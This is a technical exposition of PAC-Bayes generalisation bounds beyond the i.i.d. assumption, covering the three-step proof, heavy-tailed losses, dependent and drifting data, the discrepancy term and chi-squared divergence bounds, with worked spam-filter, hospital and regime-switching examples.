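# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds without the i.i.d. assumption: bounded variance and dependent data

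## How a PAC-Bayes bound is proved, and where independence is used

A PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality that limits how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant, and refers to the fact that the bound holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions over predictors that the bound compares, a prior and a posterior, although neither has to come from Bayes' rule. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson analysed a Bayesian-style predictor along these lines in 1997, David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999, and Olivier Catoni later sharpened them.

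Classical PAC-Bayes bounds assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every sample has the same distribution and none carries information about another. They also assume that no single error can be very large. Weather records, hospital data and house prices all violate at least one of these assumptions. How these assumptions can be relaxed depends on where the proof uses them, which is almost entirely in one place.

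### Risk, prior and posterior

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, use the example of medical records that hold two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a disease. A learning algorithm takes a set of these records and returns a rule that predicts the disease from the markers. A loss function scores each prediction with a number. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

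Write $\theta$ for a predictor and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for its loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training samples. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training data, and the risk is the expected loss on a fresh sample:

$$r(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta)].$$

The training error $r$ can be computed from the data, but $R$ cannot, because it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data. For a single predictor picked in advance, the two are close, since $r$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers with mean $R$. When the predictor is instead chosen from many candidates for its low training error, part of that low error is due to luck, and luck can play a larger part when there are more candidates. For a finite number $M$ of candidates, the standard remedy is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all $M$ and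 leaves a term $\ln M$ in the result. This does not work for infinite sets of predictors, such as all settings of a neural network's weights.

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of predictors with a distance between distributions. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over predictors that one fixes before seeing the data. The posterior $\rho$ is a distribution that one may choose afterwards, in any way at all. To make a prediction, one draws a predictor at random from $\rho$, so the quantity to control is the average risk $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)]$. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

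$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}(\theta)\right],$$

the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero when $\rho=\pi$ and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the posterior puts weight where the prior puts none. If $\pi$ spreads its weight evenly over $M$ predictors and $\rho$ sits on a single one, it equals $\ln M$, which is how the union bound reappears as a special case.

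Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, begins with a bound that is essentially Catoni's. For a loss between 0 and 1 it goes like this. Fix the prior, a number $\lambda>0$ and a failure probability $\delta$ (the confidence parameter) before seeing any data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[R(\theta)]\le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[r(\theta)]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

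The inequality holds for all posteriors $\rho$ simultaneously, so the guarantee still applies when $\rho$ is chosen after seeing the data.

Increasing $\lambda$ increases the middle term and decreases the last. Their sum is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta))}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. But this value depends on the posterior and so on the data, while the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be fixed in advance. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) identifies two published extensions of McAllester's bound whose proofs optimised $\lambda$ after the fact without correcting for this dependence. It instead divides the possible values of the KL divergence into a finite list of cases, chooses a good $\lambda$ for each, and takes a union bound over the list, which adds a term of order $\ln n$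 or $\ln\ln n$ to the numerator.

### A worked example

Take 100 candidate spam filters, the 0–1 loss, $n=10{,}000$ i.i.d. labelled messages and $\delta=0.05$. The prior gives each filter a weight of 1/100. After looking at the messages, someone settles on one filter, so the posterior is a point mass and the KL divergence is $\ln 100\approx 4.61$, whichever filter it is. That makes this one of the few cases in which the best $\lambda$ is available beforehand: $\sqrt{8n\ln(100/0.05)}\approx 780$. The gap between true and observed error is then at most

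$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{7.60}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.0195.$$

If the filter got 12% of the messages wrong, its true error rate is at most 13.95%, with 95% confidence. (Alquier works the same case for any $M$ and gets the right bound, but his printed formula for $\lambda$ has the logarithm in the denominator, where it does not belong.)

A single filter, fixed before seeing any messages, would have had a gap of 0.0122, so choosing among 100 filters adds about 0.007. A million candidates would bring the gap to only 0.029, because the gap depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Halving the gap takes four times as many messages.

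A tighter version, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, compares the observed and true error rates through the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. For the filter with 12% observed error, it reduces the gap from 0.0195 to about 0.017. The improvement is much larger when the observed error is zero, because the gap then shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the formula bounds the true error by about 0.13%.

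### Why people want these bounds

The union bound would have worked just as well for 100 spam filters. The main argument for PAC-Bayes comes from neural networks. Older complexity measures, which describe the whole set of functions a network could represent, usually give vacuous bounds for neural networks, such as an upper limit of 100% or more on the error rate. A PAC-Bayes bound measures complexity only by how far the posterior is from the prior, and that distance can be small even when the network is very large.

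Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give a recent example in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They start from an existing judge, a language model of up to eight billion parameters that decides whether another model's answer is safe. They adapt it by training a small add-on (an adapter), round the adapter's numbers to a few bits each and compress the result. Their prior gives more weight to predictors that take fewer bits to write down, so the KL divergence of a point mass is roughly the length of the compressed file in bits times $\ln 2$. Their shortest adapter for an eight-billion-parameter judge fits in 80 bits, which gives a KL divergence of at most about 63 under their formula, which also accounts for encoding the length. Divided by the 792 samples of their smallest benchmark, this is 0.08 per sample. For BeaverTails, a public set of roughly 300,000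 labelled prompts and answers, it is about 0.0002 per sample.

On BeaverTails, the compact adapters have certified 0–1 error rates between 0.169 and 0.226, with no data held out for validation. The certificates stay non-vacuous at 792 samples. The standard adapter, LoRA, takes at least 800,000 bits, and its certificates are vacuous even with 300,000 samples. But the compact adapters have 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more test error on BeaverTails.

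Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, get a similar result for a four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Their guaranteed accuracy at $\delta=0.05$ is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

There is a dispute over what such numbers explain. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures for deep networks, argues that a tight compression bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than anything about the original network. In its experiments, the KL term hardly changed as the training set grew, though one would expect a measure of learning difficulty to respond to more data. This is a fair objection to using the bounds to explain why deep learning works, but it matters much less for a certificate,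 since the compressed judge is what gets deployed.

Both certificates rely on the classical assumptions. Lamb and colleagues assume i.i.d. prompt–answer pairs and a loss in $[0,1]$, so changing the prompts or the monitored model requires a new certificate. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, unless labelled data from the deployment distribution are available.

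### The proof in three steps

The proof of the bound for losses in $[0,1]$ takes a page and uses a change of measure, Markov's inequality and a bound on an exponential moment.

**Change of measure.** Hold the data set fixed for the moment, so that the only randomness left is in the choice of predictor. For any function $h(\theta)$,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{h}\right]\;\ge\;\ln\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[e^{h}\,\frac{d\pi}{d\rho}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[h]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi).$$

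The left-hand inequality rewrites an average under the prior as an average under the posterior. It can only lose something, namely the weight of predictors that the posterior ignores. The right-hand one is Jensen's inequality: because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Now put $h(\theta)=\lambda(R(\theta)-r(\theta))$, a scaled version of the deviation we care about, and rearrange:

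$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[R-r]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{\lambda(R-r)}\right].$$

The posterior has disappeared from the last term. This is why the final bound can cover every posterior at no extra charge. The inequality goes back to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. It contains no probability statement about the data at all, and it would hold for a data set that someone had made up. (Hölder's inequality can play the same part, and then a different divergence takes the place of KL.)

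**Markov's inequality.** Let the data be random again and call the awkward quantity $Y=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{\lambda(R-r)}]$. It is a positive random number, since $r$ depends on the sample. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random number can be much larger than its mean: it reaches $\mathbb{E}[Y]/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, because otherwise those large values alone would push the mean above $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

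$$\ln Y\le \ln\mathbb{E}[Y]+\ln(1/\delta).$$

This step introduces the confidence parameter, and it again requires no assumption about how the samples relate to one another. Ville's inequality extends it to all sample sizes at once.

**The exponential moment.** What remains is to bound $\xi=\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the expected value of the exponential of the scaled deviation. The prior does not depend on the sample, so one may swap the order of the two averages and look at one fixed predictor at a time. Its empirical risk is a sum over samples, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

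$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(R-r)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}(R-\ell_i)}\right]=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}(R-\ell_i)}\right]\le\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\frac{\lambda^2}{8n^2}}=e^{\frac{\lambda^2}{8n}}.$$

The second equality uses independence to write the expectation of a product as the product of the expectations, a step that generally fails for dependent variables. The next inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which requires the bounded loss. It states that if a variable $U$ lies in an interval of width 1, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(U-\mathbb{E}U)}]\le e^{t^2/8}$ for every $t$. The second derivative in $t$ of the logarithm of the left-hand side is the variance of $U$ under a reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4 because $U$ still lies in an interval of width 1. Integrating this bound twice gives the exponent $t^2/8$.

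Put the pieces together, divide by $\lambda$, and the theorem is there.

### What is left when the assumptions go

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) states the part of the argument that does not need independence as a theorem. Let the whole sample come from any distribution, let $f$ be any function of the sample and the predictor, and let $\xi$ be the average of $e^f$ over the data and the prior. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior average of $f$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(\xi/\delta)$. The loss may be unbounded, and the data points may depend on each other in any way. The paper explains that the classical requirements "played a role only in the technique used for controlling $\xi$".

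Alquier makes the same observation at the start of his tutorial's section on unbounded losses and dependent data. The assumptions serve only to justify applying Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality, so anyone with a substitute for those inequalities can rebuild the rest of the proof.

Rivasplata and colleagues show that the fixed prior is another requirement that matters only for $\xi$, because the two averages cannot be swapped without it. They also bound $\xi$ without a fixed prior, using a stability argument that gives a usable result when the prior depends smoothly on the training data. Their example is a Gibbs distribution, which weights predictors by the exponential of minus their scaled empirical risk. The samples are still i.i.d. in this result. Most later work broadly follows the same approach of removing one assumption and keeping the others.

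The general theorem is true but useless if $\xi$ is infinite, and nobody can compute the bound if $\xi$ is finite but unknown. Some papers leave the term in place. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026), which deals with common unbounded losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, starts from a bound with the logarithm of the exponential moment as a separate term. It then controls that term by assuming that each individual predictor has a bounded loss, even though no single limit covers them all. This moves the difficulty to another step of the proof but does not remove it.

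An extreme case shows how much dependence can weaken the bound. If every message in the spam example appears ten times, the 10,000 rows hold only 1,000 distinct messages. The product over rows no longer factorises, but the product over distinct messages does. The exponential moment is then bounded by $e^{\lambda^2/(8\cdot 1{,}000)}$ rather than $e^{\lambda^2/(8\cdot 10{,}000)}$, and the proof gives a gap of 0.062. Putting $n=10{,}000$ into the formula would give 0.0195, which the proof does not justify at 95% confidence. The effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give a bound of the same size, is 1,000. Real dependence is less regular than this, and we seldom know how many rows effectively repeat others.

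### How heavy a tail the loss may have

"i.i.d. and bounded" combines three assumptions: the samples are independent, they are identically distributed, and the loss is bounded. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose we sample recent house sales independently from one stable market and score a price model by its squared error. With prices in thousands, an error of 1,000 counts a million times as much as an error of 1, so one mansion or one misplaced zero in a database can outweigh all the other sales in the average. The sample is i.i.d., but Hoeffding's lemma does not apply because the squared error is not bounded.

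Statisticians grade losses by how quickly the probability of a large value falls off. From the strongest assumption to the weakest, with $R$ for the mean of the loss $\ell$:

| Class | Condition | A loss that belongs here but not in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | $0\le\ell\le C$ always | 0–1 loss |
| Sub-Gaussian | $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(\ell-R)}]\le e^{ct^2}$ for some $c$ and all $t$ | absolute error under Gaussian noise |
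| Sub-exponential | $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(\ell-R)}]$ finite for all $t$ near 0 | squared error under Gaussian noise |
| Finite variance | $\mathbb{E}[(\ell-R)^2]<\infty$ | a lognormal loss |
| Finite $p$-th moment, $1<p<2$ | $\mathbb{E}[\lvert\ell-R\rvert^p]<\infty$ | a loss whose tail probability falls like $x^{-3/2}$ |

Each row includes the losses in the rows above it. The same three steps work for sub-Gaussian losses, with the term $\lambda/(8n)$ replaced by $c\lambda/n$. (Alquier's printed theorem has the square of the constant, but his own derivation gives the constant itself.) Gaussian losses with variance $\sigma^2$ have $c=\sigma^2/2$. The proof also works for sub-exponential losses, provided that $\lambda/n$ is small enough for the exponential moment to exist. Alquier calls these losses "almost" bounded, which is apt because very large values are so improbable that they hardly matter.

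Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give two examples of distributions with finite variance but no exponential moment. A Pareto distribution with shape parameter 3, a standard model for incomes and insurance claims, has variance 3/4 but no exponential moment. The lognormal distribution has no exponential moment either, even though its moments of every order are finite. For losses like these, called heavy-tailed, we may only be able to justify an assumption about the variance or some lower moment.

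The variance of the squared loss depends on the fourth moment of the prediction error, so it can be infinite even when the errors have finite variance. This happens, for example, when the errors follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom.

For a loss with infinite variance, the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate is also lost. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) bounds the expected gap between risk and empirical risk assuming only a finite $q$-th moment, with $q$ between 1 and 2. The bound shrinks like $n^{-(1-1/q)}$. At $q=1.5$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times the data instead of four, and at $n=10{,}000$ the factor is 0.046 instead of 0.01. If only the mean is finite, no fixed power of $n$ gives a valid rate for every such loss.

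An upper bound on the risk needs the exponential moment of $R-\ell$, not of $\ell-R$. If the loss is nonnegative, $R-\ell$ never exceeds $R$, so its exponential moment is finite however heavy the upper tail of the loss is. Heavy tails can still make the empirical risk too low, because the rare, very large losses that make up much of the risk may be missing from the sample. The bound on this exponential moment therefore depends on the second moment of the loss, or on a lower-order moment, instead of its range.

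### Dependence and drift

Weather data can violate independence while meeting the proof's other assumptions. Suppose a rule forecasts January temperatures in one city, and its loss each day is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Each January day has roughly the same distribution as the next, but a cold Monday makes a cold Tuesday more likely, and a rule that failed on Monday will probably fail on Tuesday for the same reason. The proof then fails only at the step that replaces the expectation of a product with the product of expectations. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which studies the average of the worst losses rather than of all losses, names reinforcement learning, financial forecasting and signal processing as fields where the i.i.d. assumption falls short. It makes separate assumptions about dependence and tails, and its tail assumption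 allows infinite variance.

Of the three assumptions, identical distribution is the easiest to drop, at least inside the proof. Suppose a hospital collects records over ten years while the local population ages and people move in from elsewhere. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention in their monograph that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so an influx from the mountains would lower the average among the hospital's patients. The patients' records are still independent, and the 0–1 loss is still bounded. Let $R_i$ be the expected loss on the $i$-th patient, and let $R$ be the average of the $R_i$. The exponent $\lambda(R-r)$ then splits into terms $\frac{\lambda}{n}(R_i-\ell_i)$, each with mean zero, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to each of them as before. Alquier points out that Catoni's 2007 monograph on PAC-Bayes bounds works throughout with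 observations that are independent but not necessarily identically distributed.

So the inequality still holds with the same constants. But $R$ is now defined as an average over the patients of the past ten years, while the hospital presumably wants to know about next year's patients.

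## Which risk a bound refers to when the data are not i.i.d.

For i.i.d. data, a predictor has the same risk on every fresh sample. When samples depend on one another or their distribution changes over time, "the risk" can mean at least four different things. A theorem usually bounds only one of them, and reading it as a bound on another can lead to a badly wrong forecast, even if the theorem is correct.

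### Four risks

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be the samples in order of arrival, with $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss of predictor $\theta$ on $Z_i$ as before.

The average marginal risk is the expected value of the empirical risk:

$$\bar R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(\theta)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\theta)].$$

"Marginal" means that each expectation is taken over one sample, ignoring the others. *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data* (Alquier and Guedj, 2016) uses this definition, which requires neither independence nor identical distribution. The hospital's average over ten years of patients is a risk of this kind.

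The long-run risk exists only for a stationary process, meaning that the joint distribution of any stretch of data does not depend on when the stretch starts. Every data point then has the same expected loss, and this shared value is both the long-run risk and the average marginal risk. Under weak conditions, the average loss converges to it as the sample grows.

The conditional risk is the expected loss on the next sample given the samples already seen, $\mathbb{E}[\ell_{n+1}(\theta)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n]$. Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes*, argue that this is the more promising target when predictions are made one after another. Their example is a self-driving car deciding whether there is a pedestrian in front of it. A classifier that works well in the present conditions is more useful to the car than one that works well on average. The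 conditional risk is difficult to minimise because, as *MACRO* (2018) points out, it changes at every step along with the conditional distribution.

The future risk is the expected loss under some later distribution $Q$, which may be unrelated to the distributions that produced the sample.

If the data are i.i.d. and stay so, the next sample is independent of the past and has the same distribution $Q$ as all the others, so the four risks are equal. The table gives their values for one rule with the 0–1 loss, on i.i.d. data and in three small cases that the following paragraphs work through.

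| Data | Average marginal risk | Long-run risk | Conditional risk of the next sample | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| One draw, copied 10,000 times | 12% | 12% | 0% or 100% | 12% on a fresh draw |
| Independent, drifting for ten years | 9.5% | undefined | 15% | 15% next year |
| A chain that rarely switches | 12% | 12% | 5.35% or 38.6% | 22.5% if crises become four times as long |

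### One draw, copied

Suppose someone draws one message at random, copies it 10,000 times, and runs a spam filter with a true error rate of 12% on the copies. Each copy has the same distribution as a randomly drawn message, so the data are identically distributed. But the filter is either right on all the copies or wrong on all of them, so the empirical risk is 0 with probability 0.88 and 1 with probability 0.12, the same as with a single message.

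The variance of the empirical risk shows the same thing. Alquier and Guedj expand it as a sum of covariances,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

For independent samples, only the $n$ terms with $i=j$ are nonzero, so the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. For copies, all $n^2$ terms equal $\sigma^2=0.12\times0.88=0.1056$, so the variance is 0.1056 however many copies there are. The standard deviation is then 0.325, compared with 0.00325 for 10,000 independent messages. Only distinct messages count in the classical proof, as in the example where each message appeared ten times. Here there is one distinct message, so the bound on the gap at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/2}\approx1.22$, which is vacuous.

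A better method would not avoid this. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) prove a lower bound for estimating means from data with repeated observations. In their construction, each run of identical observations provides only as much information as a single observation.

The conditional risk is trivial to learn here, although the same 10,000 rows are nearly useless for estimating the other risk. If the next row is another copy, the filter's loss on it equals its loss on every earlier row, so the empirical risk is exactly the conditional risk.

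### A slow drift

Suppose the hospital now sees 1,000 patients a year for ten years, all independent of one another. A diagnostic rule fixed before the first year has a 5% error rate in that year. As the population changes, the rate rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 14% in year ten. The average marginal risk is 9.5%. By the classical argument, with 95% confidence, the empirical risk understates this average by at most 1.22 points. If the trend continues, the error rate in year eleven is 15%.

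More data of the same kind tightens the bound, but the average risk it refers to falls further below next year's risk. After twenty years the guaranteed gap shrinks to 0.87 points, while the average marginal risk is 14.5% and next year's risk is 25%.

Relaxing the independence assumption does not change this, because the patients are already independent. Applied to these records, a theorem for dependent data that uses Alquier and Guedj's definition also bounds the 9.5%. Martingale bounds, such as those in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023), control the average of the conditional risks at past steps, which is also 9.5% for independent patients.

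A guarantee's name may not show which risk it bounds. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proves what it calls a safety guarantee for arbitrary data streams, which holds at all times simultaneously with high probability. The guarantee keeps a weighted average of conditional risks at past steps below the tolerance. Controlling this average is reasonable, but it gives no assurance about the next step if the data change.

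### A chain that rarely switches

The last case has no drift. A system is either calm or in crisis. At each step, a calm system enters a crisis with probability 0.01, and a crisis ends with probability 0.04. Calm spells last 100 steps on average and crises last 25, so the system spends 20% of its time in crisis. A rule errs on 5% of calm steps and 40% of crisis steps, so its long-run risk is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times40\%=12\%$.

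But if the system is calm now, the next step is a crisis step with probability 0.01 and the conditional risk is 5.35%. If it is in crisis now, the conditional risk is 38.6%. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, writes the difference for a calm system as a product,

$$R_{\text{next}}-R_{\text{long-run}}=(p_{01}-\pi)(R_1-R_0),$$

where $p_{01}$ is the probability of entering a crisis, $\pi$ is the share of time in crisis, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the risks in calm and crisis. This is simple algebra, since both risks are mixtures of $R_0$ and $R_1$ with different weights. Here it gives $(0.01-0.2)\times0.35=-0.0665$, or 6.65 points below the long-run risk.

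The conditional risk moves back towards the long-run risk as the prediction horizon grows. Sixty steps after a crisis step, with nothing observed in between, the expected error rate is 13.3%. Zimin and Lampert note that some earlier work on conditional risk leaves a growing gap between the sample and the point to predict. This gap makes the problem much easier for mixing processes, whose distant observations are nearly independent, but it also removes most of the difference between conditional and long-run risk.

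Their own estimator works without the gap. It averages past losses, giving more weight to those whose few preceding observations resemble the most recent ones. They tested it on 100 randomly generated processes that switch between four hidden states, each with its own labelling rule. Over a wide range of settings, a linear classifier that minimised this estimate on 5,000 samples consistently had a lower error on the next-step distribution than one trained on the plain average loss. Comparing just one preceding observation was often enough for a noticeable improvement.

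This is good evidence that the past can be informative about the next step, but the theory behind the estimator assumes a stationary mixing process. If crises began to last 100 steps instead of 25, the long-run risk would rise to 22.5%, and data from before the change would contain no sign of it.

### From past risk to future risk

Brock and Nagler call predicting the next observation "hopeless without further assumptions", because its distribution may be completely unrelated to those of the past. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, isolate the missing assumption in one term, the discrepancy. Give the past samples weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that add up to 1, and write $\mathbb{E}_{i-1}$ for the expected value given the first $i-1$ samples. Then

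$$\mathbb{E}_n[\ell_{n+1}]-\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_n[\ell_{n+1}]-\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i]}_{\text{change}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{i-1}[\ell_i]-\ell_i\big)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Each summand of the noise term has mean zero given the samples before it, so the noise is small with high probability, however the samples depend on each other. For losses of size at most $M$, Kuznetsov and Mohri bound the noise for all predictors at once by a quantity of order $M\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}$ times a factor that depends on the richness of the class. With equal weights, $M\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}$ equals $M/\sqrt n$. The discrepancy is the largest value of the change term over all predictors in the class.

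This split also works for PAC-Bayes bounds. Adding the discrepancy to a bound on the posterior average of the past conditional risks gives a bound on the posterior average of the next-step risk, because the posterior average of the change term is at most its largest value.

For i.i.d. data the discrepancy is zero. For the copied message with equal weights it is at most $1/n$, which fits the finding that the next copy is easy to predict. For the drifting hospital, with a single rule and equal weights, it is 5.5 points. For the chain, it is zero if the state is observable and only steps that followed the same state as the present one receive weight. In a crisis, about 2,000 of the 10,000 steps meet this condition. Because these weights depend on the data, the theorem has to hold for all weights at once. Kuznetsov and Mohri provide such an extension.

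Unlike a plain distance between distributions, the discrepancy also depends on the loss and the predictors. For example, suppose a random walk goes up or down by one with fixed probabilities, and each predictor forecasts the current position plus a constant. The distribution of the position keeps changing, but the forecast error depends only on the latest step, so the discrepancy is zero. Kuznetsov and Mohri give a similar example on a finite set of states.

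Nobody can compute the discrepancy without an assumption, because it involves a sample that has not arrived yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it again, into two differences. They can estimate the first, between the last $s$ steps and the weighted past, from the data, but they have to assume that the second, between the last $s$ steps and the next step, is small. If the conditional distribution changes by at most $\gamma$ per step, in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), this second difference is at most $(s+1)M\gamma/2$.

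The same factor appears in the hospital example, where the average over the last $s$ years is $(s+1)/2$ points below next year's risk. Adding the 95% sampling gap gives 4.9 points for a one-year window, 4.2 for three years and 6.7 for all ten. Two or three years is therefore the best choice, but only if we know that the error rate will keep rising by one point a year.

Faster drift also raises the lowest error any method can achieve. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a 1996 result of Barve and Long that, for binary classification with independent, drifting data, this error is at least of order $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $\gamma$ is the drift rate and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of the class. Halving this lower bound requires drift that is eight times slower.

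Brock and Nagler (2026) argue in *Beyond Discrepancy* that the discrepancy can be far too pessimistic. In one of their simulations, the noise variance rises from about 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps while the best predictor stays the same. With equal weights on the past, the discrepancy under squared loss is about 1.74 at the end. Choosing weights based on this number would discard old data that still help find the best predictor.

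They are right about choosing a predictor, where only differences between predictors matter. But a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the risk itself, and in this example every predictor's squared error has gone up by 1.74 relative to the past average. Leaving the term out would make the certificate false.

### Sudden changes

It is reasonable to assume that tomorrow will resemble the recent past when the data drift slowly, but less so when they change abruptly. In their paper on fast rates, Brock and Nagler analyse a series that is stationary between break points. For a linear model with $p$ features, a learner that uses only the $d$ observations since the last break has an excess risk (its risk minus that of the best possible predictor) of order $p\ln n/d$. The length $n$ of the whole series enters only through the logarithm, so if the last break was 500 steps ago, the excess risk with 10,000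 observations is about the same as with 500.

Including data from before the break can still help if the break was small. The bound on the error from old data grows with the square of their share in the window. With $d=500$ observations since the break and a window of 600, that share is one sixth, so the factor is 1/36.

The result assumes bounded losses, mixing conditions, and that the next observation belongs to the same regime as the latest $d$ observations. The bound therefore does not apply if a break occurs just before the next observation.

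Poudel tested whether one can foresee such a break, using 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Models trained on eight years of data predicted the direction of the next day's move over the following two years. Poudel estimated calm and crisis periods from the volatility of returns and computed a penalty from how much the share of time in crisis differed between the training and test windows.

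When computed with the crisis share that occurred in the later window, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the gap in risk. Part of this correlation arises because the calculation of the gap uses the same crisis share. When the share was estimated from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.08 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.27). The classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones almost perfectly, but eight years of prices contained too few switches between the two to predict when the next one would come.

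## Bounded variance with the chi-squared divergence

The KL change of measure introduces an exponential moment into the classical proof. Alquier and Guedj replace it with Hölder's inequality, which leaves the prior average of a power of the deviation instead. If the power is two, a finite variance is enough to control this average.

### The theorem and its proof

Fix the prior $\pi$, the confidence parameter $\delta$ and a number $p>1$, and set $q=p/(p-1)$, so that $1/p+1/q=1$. The theorem has two ingredients. The moment term

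$$M_q=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(\theta)-R(\theta)|^q\,\big]$$

measures how far the empirical risk tends to stray from the risk, for a predictor drawn from the prior. The inner expectation runs over the data. The divergence term

$$D_p(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}(\theta)\right)^p\right]-1$$

measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is an f-divergence, meaning the prior average of $f(d\rho/d\pi)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Here $f(x)=x^p-1$, while $f(x)=x\ln x$ gives the KL divergence. The case $p=2$ is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\rho\|\pi)$.

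The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]\big|\;\le\;\left(\frac{M_q}{\delta}\right)^{1/q}\big(1+D_p(\rho\|\pi)\big)^{1/p}.$$

For the proof, write $\Delta(\theta)=|r(\theta)-R(\theta)|$ and turn the posterior average into a prior average:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\rho[R-r]\big|\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\Delta\,\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\right]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta^q]\big)^{1/q}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\right)^p\right]\right)^{1/p}.$$

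The last step is Hölder's inequality, which for $p=q=2$ is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second factor is the divergence term. The first factor does not depend on $\rho$, and its $q$-th power is a non-negative random variable with mean $M_q$. By Markov's inequality, the first factor is therefore at most $(M_q/\delta)^{1/q}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since this event does not depend on $\rho$, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

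These steps do not assume that the data are independent or identically distributed. Assumptions about the data are needed only to bound $M_q$. The theorem therefore applies even to the single message copied 10,000 times. In that case $M_2$ is the variance, 0.1056, and at $\delta=0.05$ the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{0.1056/0.05}\approx1.45$, which is valid but vacuous.

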